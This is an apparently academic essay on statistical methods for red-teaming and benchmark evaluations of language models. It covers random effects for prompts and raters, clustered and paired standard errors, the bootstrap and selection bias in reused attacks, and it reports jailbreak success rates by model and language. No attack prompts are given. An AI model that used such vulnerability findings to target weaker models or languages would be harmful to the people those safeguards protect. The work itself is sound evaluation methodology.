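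Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015), in *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model*, explain how to convert one figure into the other. The exact method is to average the probability over the whole distribution of random effects. A good approximation divides the logit by a factor that depends on σ², the total variance of the random effects:

logit of the average ≈ logit for the typical case / √(1 + 0.346σ²)

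Here σ² is 3.67 + 0.43 = 4.10 and the factor is 1.56. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's logit of −3.54 becomes −2.28, or 9.3%, and GPT-4o's −2.64 becomes −1.70, or 15.5%. The exact method gives 9.4% and 16.2%. The conversion therefore explains most of the gap between the model-based and observed figures.

Much of the remaining gap has the same cause. The model-based figures come from averaging the logits for text-only prompts and prompts with images, and then converting the average to a probability. GPT-4o's two logits are far apart, at −1.44 and −3.84. Converting each one separately gives 28% and 8%, which average 18%, close to the observed 19%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same steps give 10%, compared with the observed 11%.

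Pavlou and colleagues showed by simulation that using the typical figure, which sets the random effects to zero, makes predictions for new groups too extreme. They measured the calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are spread out correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme. At the highest intraclass correlation they tried, 0.30 on the logit scale, the slope was 0.79 with the typical figure and 0.98 with the exact method. In Van Doren and Ford's data, prompts and raters together have an intraclass correlation of about 0.55, so the distortion should be larger.

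Odds ratios also depend on whether they compare the AI models on a single prompt or compare their averages over all prompts. For a given prompt and rater, the regression estimates that Pixtral 12B's odds of producing a harmful reply are about 86 times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The observed average rates of 62% and 11% give an odds ratio of about 13, and both figures can be correct. But a safety report that quotes the 86 beside an observed success rate will confuse readers, and anyone who wants to know how often attacks succeed needs the average.

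### Ford and colleagues' bilingual study

In the bilingual study, which put the same 363 scenarios to successors of these four AI models, Ford and colleagues fitted a cumulative logit model to the 52,272 harm ratings and a logistic model to attack success, defined as a rating above 1. The standard deviation between prompts was 1.80 in the harm model and 1.74 in the success model. The four AI models' logits in the success model have a standard deviation of about 1.2, which supports the researchers' conclusion that the choice of prompt mattered more than the choice of AI model.

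The observed success rates, as a share of judgements, were:

| AI model | English | Mexican Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Qwen Omni | 31.2% | 35.6% |
| Pixtral Large | 50.5% | 32.0% |

Pixtral Large was the most vulnerable in English and Qwen Omni in Spanish. Ford and colleagues argue that a stricter or more lenient Spanish panel can't explain this difference, because it would move all four rates in the same direction. They attribute the difference to safety training that relies mainly on English feedback, but they could not test that explanation because they had access only to the AI models' outputs.

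They also report that success rates fell between generations, with Mistral's dropping from 62.4% to 41.2%. But the first figure covers only English, while the second also includes the Spanish results. In English alone, Mistral's rate fell to 50.5%. OpenAI's rate barely moved, from 19.2% to 18.1%.

### The cost of leaving out interactions

On the harm scale, Ford and colleagues report an odds ratio of 9.61 for Pixtral Large against Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a 95% credible interval from 8.97 to 10.36. The interval is 0.144 wide on the logit scale, and dividing by 2 × 1.96 gives a standard error of about 0.037, which is very small for a study with 363 scenarios.

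The formula in the paper's appendix shows why. Its fixed effects are the AI model, modality and language with all their interactions, plus the rater's age and gender. Its only random effects are intercepts for prompts and raters. Without wᵢⱼ, the regression assumes that, within each language and modality, the gap between Pixtral Large and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the same for every scenario. Without a reply term, it treats the nine ratings of one reply as nine separate pieces of evidence about the AI model. Each AI model has 13,068 ratings, but they cover only 1,452 replies to 363 scenarios.

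A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Assume that the prompt-by-model interaction has a standard deviation of 1 for each AI model. (This value is an assumption, since the published regression doesn't estimate it.) The gap between two AI models then has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 from one scenario to the next, and the average gap over 363 scenarios has a standard error of √(2/363) = 0.074 from this source alone. That is twice the reported standard error from all sources. Together they give √(0.037² + 0.074²) = 0.083, and the interval for the odds ratio widens to roughly 8.2 to 11.3. (The odds ratio itself would probably change a little too, because conditional odds ratios tend to grow when a regression accounts for more random variation.)

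The wider interval applies to claims about similar scenarios. For claims about only the 363 tested scenarios, the interval should reflect only chance variation in individual replies and ratings.

Pixtral Large is clearly more vulnerable than Claude Sonnet 4.5 either way, but smaller differences are less certain. In Spanish, Qwen Omni's odds of a more harmful rating were 1.29 times Pixtral Large's, a gap of 0.25 on the logit scale with a reported standard error of 0.04. Including the assumed prompt-by-model interaction raises the standard error to about 0.08. If raters also differed in how they judge particular AI models, with an assumed standard deviation of 0.3, the panel of nine would contribute another √(2 × 0.3²/9) = 0.14. The combined standard error would be about 0.16, and the interval for the gap would include zero. The shift between languages is much larger, at 1.2 logits, and rater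 differences of that size could not explain it. So the evidence that language changes the gap between these two AI models is stronger than the evidence that Qwen Omni is the worse of the two in Spanish.

Psychologists have argued about the same omission for years. In their experiments, many people respond to the same words or sentences, and an effect can vary by person and by sentence. They call a random effect for this variation a *random slope*, and wᵢⱼ is one example. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, recommend including every random slope that the design allows, because a regression with only random intercepts treats repeated measurements of one unit's peculiarity as independent evidence for a general effect.

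Barr simulated experiments with 24 units and no true effect, so a test at the 5% level should have found an effect 5% of the time. With random intercepts alone, collecting more measurements, such as ratings, made false positives more common. The tests found an effect 17% of the time with four measurements per unit in each condition, 27% with eight and 40% with sixteen. Including the random slope brought the rate down to about 6% in every case.

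Those tests compared the effect of a factor that varies within units between two groups of units. Ford and colleagues run the same kind of test to see whether role-play prompts lose more effectiveness in Spanish than prompts that add noise or distractions. Each prompt has one strategy but appears in both languages. They report an odds ratio of 0.45, with an interval from 0.36 to 0.56. There were 127 role-play scenarios and only 33 that added noise. If the effect of translation varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of 1 (again an assumption), the standard error would double and the interval would run from about 0.29 to 0.70, which still excludes 1.

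Adding every possible term can also cause problems. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) accept that random intercepts alone can produce too many false positives, but argue that the fullest regression can lose statistical power, the ability to detect real effects. A regression with more variance terms than the data can support may also fail to give a stable answer, and Bayesian fitting with weak priors doesn't fix that. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, takes a middle position. The sample code includes only random intercepts, with a note to add slopes where the design calls for them unless the fit fails.

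In Barr's simulations, including the slope reduced power only slightly, from 50% to 47% with four measurements per condition, after correction for false positives. The case for leaving out wᵢⱼ is also weak for a dataset as large as the bilingual one, where each scenario has 36 ratings for each AI model. With only one reply per version of a prompt, an analyst could not fully separate a prompt's specific effect on an AI model from random variation between replies, but could still estimate how much the gap between AI models varies across scenarios. Ford and colleagues have published their ratings and analysis scripts, so others can refit the regression with the missing term and replace the assumed standard deviation of 1 with an estimate.

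## Whether prompts should count as a random sample

The crossed regression treats each prompt's effect as a draw from a bell curve, but red-teamers don't draw prompts at random. They think them up, copy them from earlier studies or generate them from templates. The argument for treating prompts as a sample anyway has three premises:

1. The claim concerns more prompts than the study tested.
2. The tested prompts can stand in for that larger population.
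3. Prompts differ in how well they work.

If all three hold, another set of prompts would have given a somewhat different result, so the margin of error should include the variation between prompts.

The third premise is the easiest to check, because a study with several prompts measures it directly, though the answer depends on the outcome being measured. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 AI models for uses of a plastic bottle. They worded the request in ten ways and collected 100 replies for each pairing of model and wording. The choice of prompt explained 36% of the variance in the originality of the ideas, but only 4% in the number of ideas per reply. Most of the dispute is about the first two premises.

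### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

The argument comes from research on language. Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether people recognise nouns faster than verbs, and tests 20 of each on a group of students. At the time, the usual analysis treated the students as a sample of people but the words as fixed, so a significant result showed only that other students would probably also recognise those 20 nouns faster than those 20 verbs. Coleman raised the problem in 1964, and Herbert Clark made it famous in 1973 as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy".

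Clark's remedy combines two ordinary tests. For a comparison of two conditions, the test statistic F is the difference between their averages divided by its standard error, squared. F₁ uses the standard error across participants, and F₂ uses the standard error across items. Clark combined them as

min F′ = F₁F₂/(F₁ + F₂)

Suppose role-play prompts succeed 12 points more often than another type, and the standard error of this difference is 4 points across raters and 5 points across prompts. Then F₁ is (12/4)² = 9 and F₂ is (12/5)² = 5.8, both above the usual threshold of about 4, but min F′ is only 3.5. Min F′ is lower because a result that must hold for both new raters and new prompts is subject to both sources of error. The formula in effect adds the two squared standard errors, which gives a combined standard error of √(16 + 25) = 6.4 points, and (12/6.4)² = 3.5.

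Many psychologists instead reported F₁ and F₂ separately and accepted a result if both were significant. Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen (1999) point out in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* that Clark never recommended this practice and that it has no statistical basis. It would have led to the wrong conclusion in the example above.

Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments to see how often each test finds an effect that isn't there. In extreme cases, F₁ or F₂ alone found false effects at least ten times as often as intended. Clark's statistic, min F′, was very conservative when items differed little, partly because random noise in individual responses enters both standard errors and is therefore counted twice.

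Mixed-effects regression later replaced these formulas. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) showed in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items* how to fit participants and items as crossed random effects in a single analysis that also handles missing data. Social psychologists often show participants photographs of particular people to represent a whole group. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) found in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* that researchers still seldom accounted for the choice of photographs, despite many warnings.

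### Chosen materials and exchangeability

Wike and Church (1976) objected that experimenters choose their words and hardly ever draw them at random. Jacob Cohen agreed in "Random Means Random", his contribution to the published *Discussion of Wike and Church's comments* (1976). The objection matters because a margin of error describes how results would vary if someone repeated the random draw. If nobody made a random draw, it is unclear what the wider margin describes.

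One reply to the objection that prompts aren't randomly sampled is that people in experiments usually aren't either. Baayen and colleagues note that psychologists mostly test whoever is available at the local university, and still treat participants as random because they want to learn about language users in general. They add that a language has far too many possible words and sentences for any experiment to include them all. There are also too many possible attacks on an AI model to test them all. Treating the prompts as fixed doesn't make a general claim safer either, because the margin of error then leaves out variation between prompts.

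The regression assumes only that the prompts are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known in advance sets some of them apart. Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves like independent draws from one unknown distribution. An analyst can therefore use a random-effects distribution for prompts that weren't randomly sampled.

Exchangeability among the tested prompts justifies only partial pooling between them. Claims about untested prompts also require those prompts to be exchangeable with the tested ones. Random sampling would guarantee this. Without it, the analyst has to argue for exchangeability from how people wrote or chose the prompts. The corpus-linguistics guide *Statistical models* similarly distinguishes the population that a sample represents from the population that the researcher cares about. A random effect extends a conclusion only to the population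 that the sample represents.

Often the levels differ in ways known in advance. In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI models in up to 63 languages and treated language as a random effect. One would not expect the languages to be interchangeable, and average scores rose from 42% for those with the least digital text and data to 70% for those with the most. Predictors such as script, language family and distance from English accounted for 79% of the variance between languages on understanding tasks and 92% on reasoning tasks. Treating the remaining differences as random is much more plausible. Van Doren and Ford's predictors for attack strategy and category of harm serve the same purpose.

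The ten prompts in Haase and colleagues' study are harder to treat as a random sample. They consist of a baseline, five deliberate strategies (such as giving the AI model a creative persona) and four slight changes to the baseline, including one that adds spelling errors. The regression treats all ten as draws from one bell curve, but they represent no obvious population. The 36% of variance that the prompts explained also depends on this mix, and would probably have been lower with more slight changes and fewer strategies.

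### Conflicting definitions of "fixed" and "random"

Part of the disagreement is over what "fixed" and "random" effects mean. Gelman (2005) collected five definitions and showed that they conflict. For example, a red team might repeat the same 200 known attacks after every update, care only about those attacks, and use partial pooling to estimate how well each one works. The prompt effects are then fixed under the definition based on interest in the specific prompts, but random under the definition based on partial pooling.

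| An effect is random if... | Are the 200 attacks random? |
|---|---|
| it varies from one unit to another | Yes |
| the researcher cares about the population behind the levels | No |
| the tested levels are a small part of the population | No |
| the researcher assumes that it comes from a probability distribution | Yes |
| the researcher estimates it with partial pooling | Yes |

Gelman recommended dropping the terms "fixed" and "random" and describing effects as constant or varying. The table also separates how a team estimates the individual effects from what it claims, two decisions that are easy to confuse. A team can use partial pooling to estimate the effects whether its claim is about the 200 attacks or about attacks like them, but the margin of error depends on which claim it makes. *Statistical models* likewise treats fixed and random analyses as valid answers to different questions.

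### Matched materials

Raaijmakers and colleagues argued that many experiments don't need Clark's correction. If an experimenter matches the items across conditions, or uses the same items in every condition, differences in item difficulty can't favour one condition. The ordinary F₁ is then the right test, and a correction would only make real effects harder to find.

Most comparisons of AI models give every model the same prompts, so a prompt's general strength cancels out. But using the same prompts doesn't remove the prompt-by-model interaction. A follow-up paper, *A further look at "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (2003), discusses this problem as the case where only some items show the effect.

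Suppose AI model X fails on 30 of 100 prompts and AI model Y on 20. If every prompt is 10 points more likely to work against X, the underlying gap would be the same on another 100 prompts. If instead the gap comes entirely from ten prompts that always work against X and never against Y, and the other 90 have the same result on both, the difference is 1 for ten prompts and 0 for 90. Its standard deviation is then 0.3, which gives a standard error of 3 points over 100 prompts and a margin of error of about ±6 points when generalizing to new prompts. The argument for skipping the correction therefore holds for general claims only if the gap is much the same across prompts, which researchers can check with a crossed study.

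### When the tested list is the whole population

The first premise fails when people care about the benchmark itself, for example because a developer has promised to block a particular list of attacks or a regulator has specified one. The margin of error should then exclude variation between prompts, for the reasons given earlier about success on the tested prompts. But public claims about safety are rarely limited to a fixed list of prompts.

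There are cases in between. If a team draws n prompts at random from a catalogue of N, the part of the variance that comes from the choice of prompts is

(B/n) × (1 − n/N)

where B is again the variance between prompts. When the catalogue is endless, the second factor is 1 and the prompts are fully random. When the team tests the whole catalogue, it is 0 and they are fixed. In the earlier example B was 0.054 and n was 200, so the choice of prompts contributed a standard error of 1.6 points. If the 200 came from a catalogue of 250, it would contribute only 0.7 points to the margin for that catalogue.

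### Prompts written to succeed, and copies of one template

The second premise needs the most care in red-teaming. Van Doren and Ford's red-teamers set out to get harmful replies, so their prompts can reasonably represent what other experienced red-teamers would write given the same brief. The prompts provide little evidence of how often ordinary requests lead to harm, and they may also understate what a more persistent attacker could do. An average over prompts is also the wrong quantity for a claim about the worst prompts.

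Comparisons between AI models become unfair when the people writing the prompts can see how one of them responds. In Anthropic's 2022 study, workers picked the more harmful of two replies at every turn, so their later messages built on the weaknesses of the AI model they were attacking. Replaying those messages against another AI model would probably make it look safer than it is.

Near-duplicates cause a different problem. Some of Anthropic's workers filled in one template many times, and automated methods can produce thousands of prompts this way. Prompts from the same template are more alike than prompts from different ones, so the full set isn't exchangeable. Suppose ten templates produce 20 prompts each, and the intraclass correlation within a template is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 200 prompts carry about as much information as 19 independent ones. A random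 effect for the template accounts for the similarity, but ten templates give only a rough estimate of how much templates vary.

### Prompts kept because they broke an earlier model

Red teams often save the attacks that worked on one AI model and reuse them on the next. This is a sensible way to check whether old weaknesses have returned. But if red teams also use these attacks to compare the two models, the new one can look safer even when it isn't, because the attacks were chosen for having worked on the old one.

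Suppose a team has 1,000 candidate prompts. Of these, 100 always break both AI models, 100 break only the old one, 100 break only the new one, and 700 break neither. Each model fails on 200 prompts, so the two are equally safe. The team then keeps only the 200 prompts that broke the old model.

| Share of prompts that succeed | All 1,000 prompts | The 200 kept prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old AI model | 20% | 100% |
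| New AI model | 20% | 50% |

The new model appears to have halved the attack success rate because the comparison includes all 100 prompts that break only the old model and none of the 100 that break only the new one. Running the old model again doesn't correct this, because it fails on all 200 prompts every time.

Randomness in the replies can add to the bias. If every prompt worked 20% of the time against both the old and the new AI model, and the team kept only those that worked on a single try against the old one, the old model's recorded rate on the list would be 100% and the new model's would be about 20%. In this case, rerunning the list on the old model would reveal the bias, because its rate would also be about 20%.

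A mixed-effects regression can't correct for the selection if the 800 discarded prompts are missing from the data. A team that kept them could try a random 100 on the new AI model. About 12 or 13 would succeed, which scales up to about 100 of the 800. Adding the 100 successes from the kept list gives 200 out of 1,000, the correct 20%. When Ford and colleagues compared generations of AI models, they avoided this kind of selection by reusing all 726 of the 2025 prompts, including those that had failed.

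### How many random slopes to include

Even researchers who accept all three premises disagree about how much variation to model. The dispute described earlier is mainly about how to make that choice. Barr and colleagues base it on the study's design, while Matuschek and colleagues base it on the data. In the 2017 version of their paper, Matuschek and colleagues suggest comparing regressions with and without the slope, using a lenient significance threshold of 0.20 so that the slope is dropped only when there is little sign of it.

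An example in Baayen and colleagues' paper shows the risk of relying on the data to decide whether to include a random effect. They invented response times for three people, three words and two timings. A shorter delay sped people up by 8, 17.5 and 31.5 milliseconds, an average of 19. A regression with a random slope estimated a correlation of exactly −1 between two of the random effects, a sign that it had more terms than 18 observations could support. A test comparing it with a simpler regression gave a p-value of 0.23. By the usual standards, the analyst would drop the slope, even though the researchers had built differences between people into the data.

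With so few people, a non-significant test is very weak evidence that the effect doesn't vary. Studies with hundreds of prompts, like the bilingual one, rarely have this problem, but with only a few prompts neither rule is reliable. The analyst can fit both regressions and report whether the conclusion changes.

### Yarkoni's generalizability crisis

Tal Yarkoni's *The generalizability crisis* (2022) extends Clark's argument from words to other parts of a study. Psychologists make claims about people and situations in general, but their regressions usually treat only the participants as a sample. The task, instructions, experimenter and laboratory could also have been different.

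One of Yarkoni's examples is a large replication in which dozens of laboratories used the same video to test whether describing a robber's face makes it harder to recognise later. He recalculated the interval for the effect, assuming different amounts of variation between videos. When he assumed moderate variation, the interval included zero, despite the large number of participants. The study could not measure this variation because it used only one video. A red-teaming exercise with one set of instructions and one pool of attackers has the same weakness, however many prompts it collects.

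Lakens, Uygun-Tunç and Tunç replied in *There is no generalizability crisis* that Yarkoni's remedy is impossible because it requires sampling from the universe of all possible ways to test a psychological idea, which nobody can define. In their view, scientists establish how general a theory is by testing its predictions in new settings. Bear and Phillips argued in *Random effects won't solve the problem of generalizability* that the variation that matters is often systematic, and that treating it as a random effect would hide what researchers should be explaining.

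This dispute matters for attack success rates, because a rate is always an average over some set of prompts. It matters less for the claim that an AI model can be made to give bomb-making instructions, which one successful prompt is enough to show. Bear and Phillips's point is another reason to include predictors such as attack strategy.

### The reanalysis of GSM-Symbolic

A dispute about mathematical reasoning shows how much these choices can matter. Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) turned 100 school-level word problems from GSM8K, a public benchmark, into templates. They changed the names and numbers to make 50 variants of each problem, or 5,000 in total, and called the result GSM-Symbolic. Most of the 25 AI models they tested did worse on the variants than on the originals, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

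Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of these AI models, all of them small by current standards. For each one they fitted a logistic mixed-effects regression:

logit(probability of a correct answer) = β₀ + β₁ × variant + uᵢ

Here "variant" is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a variant, and uᵢ is a random intercept for template i. The standard deviation between templates ranged from 2.2 to 4.2 logits, so some problems were far harder than others.

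The regression has no random slope, so it assumes that rewriting a problem changes the odds by the same factor for every template. Długosz and colleagues largely made up for this when computing the intervals. They drew 100 templates with replacement from the original 100, refitted the regression, and repeated this 2,000 times. Because each draw includes or omits whole templates, the intervals reflect any differences between templates in the effect of rewriting. They had earlier found significant changes in ten AI models using p-values from a single fit, and found them in eight using resampling.

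They also found that the variants tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. They therefore refitted the regression for the eight AI models with a measure of the size of the numbers in each problem.

| Result | AI models |
|---|---|
| Lower score on the variants | 19 of 20 |
| Significant change at the 5% level | 8 |
| Still significant after allowing for larger numbers | 4 |
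| Significant after correcting for 20 separate tests | 1 |

The last row comes from the first regression and uses a stricter threshold, because otherwise about one in 20 tests of AI models with no real change would be significant by chance. Only Microsoft's phi-2 still showed a significant drop, from 60% to 40%. The drop also remained significant after allowing for larger numbers. But when Długosz and colleagues had phi-2 write a short program and let a computer do the arithmetic, the difference was no longer significant. They suggest that phi-2 has trouble calculating with larger numbers, while its reasoning is mostly intact.

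The reanalysis weakens the claim that all these AI models fail at reasoning, but it doesn't show that the other 19 were unaffected. Every significant drop was at least 6.9 points, and the tests had little chance of detecting smaller ones. For one version of Mistral 7B, a drop of 5 points had a p-value of 0.19, which implies a standard error of about 3.8 points. A true drop of 5 points would then be significant only about a quarter of the time.

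Across all 20 AI models, the average drop was 5.3 points. Scores fell for 19 of them, which is suggestive, but the drops aren't independent evidence because every AI model answered the same problems and the larger numbers could have affected them all. Długosz and colleagues fitted each AI model separately. A single regression covering all 20, with random slopes for templates and a term for the size of the numbers, would test the average drop directly.

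## Clustered errors, paired differences and the bootstrap as alternatives

Długosz and colleagues used a regression with no random slope, but their intervals still reflected differences between templates because they resampled whole templates. This suggests a general objection to mixed-effects regression. If we only need a margin of error for an average, we may be able to compute it directly from the scores, without assuming that prompt effects are normally distributed or choosing which interactions to include. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, takes this approach. Two of Miller's proposals, clustered standard errors and paired differences, are especially useful for red-teaming.

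### Clustering on the prompt

A *cluster* is a group of scores that may be correlated, such as all the ratings of replies to one prompt. A clustered standard error allows any pattern of correlation within clusters and assumes only that the clusters are independent of each other. Miller's formula starts from the ordinary squared standard error and adds a term for every pair of scores in the same cluster. With N scores in total, it simplifies to

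clustered standard error = (1/N) × √(sum over clusters of Tₖ²)

where Tₖ is the total, for cluster k, of each score minus the overall mean. If the scores in a cluster tend to be high or low together, Tₖ is large. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel out.

In the invented study with 24 ratings, each prompt had six ratings and the overall rate was 42%, so we would expect 2.5 positive ratings per prompt. The prompts had 5, 0, 4 and 1, so their deviations total 2.5, −2.5, 1.5 and −1.5. The clustered standard error is √17/24 = 0.17. The earlier calculation from the four prompt averages gave 0.20 because it divides by the number of prompts minus one. The clustered formula is somewhat too small when there are only a few clusters, but with 200 prompts the difference is negligible.

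Miller computed clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic's AI models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same maths problems in several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

### Comparing two AI models prompt by prompt

Suppose a team tries 200 prompts once each against AI models X and Y, and a single judge scores the replies.

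| | Y harmful | Y not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X harmful** | 24 | 22 | 46 |
| **X not harmful** | 8 | 146 | 154 |
| **Total** | 32 | 168 | 200 |

Attacks succeeded on 23% of prompts against X and 16% against Y, a gap of 7 points. An analyst who had only the two rates would combine their standard errors as √(SE_X² + SE_Y²), which gives the gap a standard error of 3.9 points and a 95% interval from −0.7 to 14.7.

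Miller recommends subtracting the two scores for each prompt first. The difference is 1 for 22 prompts, −1 for eight and 0 for the other 170. Its variance is 30/200 − 0.07² = 0.145, so the standard error is √(0.145/200) = 2.7 points. The interval narrows to between 1.7 and 12.3 and no longer includes zero. The gain comes from the correlation r between the two sets of scores, which is 0.54 here:

SE_paired² = SE_X² + SE_Y² − 2r × SE_X × SE_Y

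If the two AI models have equally variable scores, a correlation of 0.5 between them halves the variance of the difference. Miller's worked example reduces it by only a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but the formula gives 1/12. With the corrected variance, a benchmark needs about 727 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, not the roughly 969 that Miller estimates.

Paired differences also include the prompt-by-model interaction automatically. In the bilingual study, Ford and colleagues' regression left this term out, which probably made its intervals too narrow. An analyst could instead average the ratings for each AI model on each scenario, subtract one model's average from another's, and calculate the margin of error from the spread of the 363 differences. If a scenario is unusually effective against one AI model, its difference reflects that without a separate term.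 However, this method estimates only the gap between models and its margin of error, not how much prompts vary in strength or which prompts are dangerous.

### When raters are a sample too

Clustering on prompts assumes that scores for different prompts are independent. Two prompts' scores are correlated if the same person rated both, because a harsh rater pushes both scores up. The problem is worst when every rater scores every reply. Each prompt's average then includes the same mix of harsh and lenient raters, so the spread between prompts does not reflect how much the raters differ.

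The remedy is to cluster on both factors. If V stands for a squared clustered standard error, the two-way version is

V = V(prompts) + V(raters) − V(prompt–rater combinations)

V(prompts) covers pairs of scores that share a prompt, and V(raters) covers pairs that share a rater. Both terms include the pairs that share a prompt and a rater, so the formula subtracts those pairs once. It assumes that two scores are uncorrelated if they share neither a prompt nor a rater.

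For example, suppose 20 raters each score one reply to each of 200 prompts and judge 10% of the replies harmful. Let the variance be 0.054 between prompts, 0.0064 between raters (a standard deviation of 8 points) and 0.03 from everything else. The methods then give roughly these results:

| Method | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,000 scores treated as independent | 0.5 points | ±0.9 points |
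| Clustered on prompts | 1.7 points | ±3.3 points |
| Clustered on prompts and raters | 2.4 points | ±4.8 points |

With 2,000 prompts and the same 20 raters, clustering on prompts alone would give a margin of ±1.0, while the correct margin would be ±3.7. The one-way margin keeps shrinking as prompts are added, even though the uncertainty about raters stays the same. Clustering on prompts is enough, however, if the claim concerns only these 20 raters.

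When the same people score two AI models, a rater's general harshness cancels out of the comparison. The rater-by-model interaction remains, so an analysis of paired differences clustered on prompts would still have missed the possible bias of the Spanish panel in the bilingual study.

### Resampling prompts and raters

The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by drawing new datasets from the existing one, with replacement, and measuring how much the result varies. Drawing individual rows is wrong for crossed data because, like the pooled formula, it treats every score as independent.

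The *pigeonhole bootstrap* draws prompts and raters separately. In the example, the computer would draw 200 prompts and 20 raters with replacement, keep the scores those raters gave those prompts, and recompute the average. If it draws a prompt twice and a rater three times, their score appears six times in the new dataset. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) illustrates this with participants and words. If a rater never scored a prompt, the new dataset has no score for that pair. In a study of several AI models, each draw can keep the scores for all the models, so the same procedure gives an interval for the difference between two of them.

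Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap can give exactly the right variance for crossed data, even for a simple average with no missing scores. He also showed that resampling rows and columns separately gives a variance that is only slightly too large. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, extended this result to unbalanced data, including cases where some rows or columns vary more than others. For N scores, the variances are approximately:

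- true variance: (ν_P σ_P² + ν_R σ_R² + σ_E²)/N
- resampling individual scores: (σ_P² + σ_R² + σ_E²)/N
- pigeonhole bootstrap: ((ν_P + 2)σ_P² + (ν_R + 2)σ_R² + 3σ_E²)/N

Here σ_P², σ_R² and σ_E² are the variances from prompts, raters and everything else. ν_P is the number of scores that share a prompt with a typical score (counting itself), and ν_R is the number that share its rater. In the example, ν_P is 20 and ν_R is 200, and the pigeonhole bootstrap gives a margin of about ±5.0 points instead of the correct ±4.8. The excess can be larger when σ_E² dominates. In the worst case, the variance is three times its correct value and the margin is 1.7 times its correct width.

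Owen notes that subtracting twice the variance obtained by resampling individual scores would remove the excess. When each rater scores each prompt once, the subtraction gives almost exactly the two-way clustered formula, which explains why the two methods usually agree. But it can also produce a negative variance, and Owen suggests that a slightly wide interval may be better. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the method to more than two crossed factors.

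Both methods need a reasonable number of raters. The invented study with 24 ratings has only three, too few to estimate how much raters vary. They gave 3, 4 and 3 positive scores, which are closer together than chance would usually produce, so the two-way formula gives a standard error of 0.13, lower than the 0.17 from clustering on prompts alone. A common partial remedy is to replace the factor of 1.96 with a larger one from the *t* distribution, such as 2.78 for five clusters.

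### Small samples and rates near zero

Clustered and paired standard errors rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent scores approximately follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how well this approximation works for small benchmarks. They simulated 80,000 datasets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, with known success rates, and measured *coverage*, the share of intervals that contained the true rate.

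With 100 independent questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse with fewer questions. Bootstrap coverage was also below 95%. In small datasets with clustered questions, neither ordinary nor clustered standard errors gave the intended coverage, and intervals for paired differences also covered too little. Bayesian intervals did well in all these settings.

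The simulations somewhat favoured the Bayesian intervals because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true success rates from the same uniform distribution they used as the prior, which practically guarantees correct coverage on average. They also tried other distributions and found that Bayesian coverage was generally no worse than that of the usual intervals, and often better.

For independent yes-or-no scores there is a good method that needs no prior, the *Wilson interval*. It contains every true rate p that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate p̂, using the standard error that p itself would imply. With z = 1.96, its limits are

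[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Suppose two of 50 attacks succeed. The usual interval runs from −1.4% to 9.4%, which includes impossible rates, while the Wilson interval runs from 1.1% to 13.5%. If none of the 50 succeed, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 7.1%.

The Wilson interval assumes independent scores, but an analyst can adapt it by replacing n with the effective sample size. In the example with 20 raters, the 4,000 scores carry as much information as 0.09/0.024² ≈ 150 independent ones. The Wilson interval is then about 6% to 16%. This adjustment fails if no attack succeeds, because an analyst can't estimate an effective sample size from scores that don't vary.

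### Comparisons with hierarchical Bayesian regression

Luettgau and colleagues argue that adding error bars and t-tests isn't enough, partly because these methods need more data than expensive tests of AI agents can provide. They demonstrate their hierarchical regressions in three comparisons using two datasets of real test results.

In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The regression estimated scores of 47% (95% interval 44% to 49%) for coding and 84% (83% to 85%) for reasoning. Luettgau and colleagues report that conventional standard errors were much narrower than these intervals, but a standard error must be multiplied by 1.96 to be comparable with half the width of a 95% interval. The resulting conventional intervals are about 44% to 50% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning, almost the same as the regression's.

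The two approaches differ more on the overall score. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning, while the regression's estimate lies midway between the two domains. This difference comes mainly from the choice of weights, and averaging the two domain scores would have much the same effect. The regression also treats the domains as a sample from a larger set, but two domains provide very little information about how much domains vary, so the prior matters a lot. The prior puts the standard deviation between domains at around 0.1 on the logit scale, whereas these two differ by about 1.8.

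The second comparison tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet against GPT-4o on four benchmarks. The t-tests and the regression both found clear differences on the same two, one made up of data-science coding problems and the other of yes-or-no reading questions. Neither method paired the two AI models' answers to the same question, so the comparison does not test Miller's paired differences.

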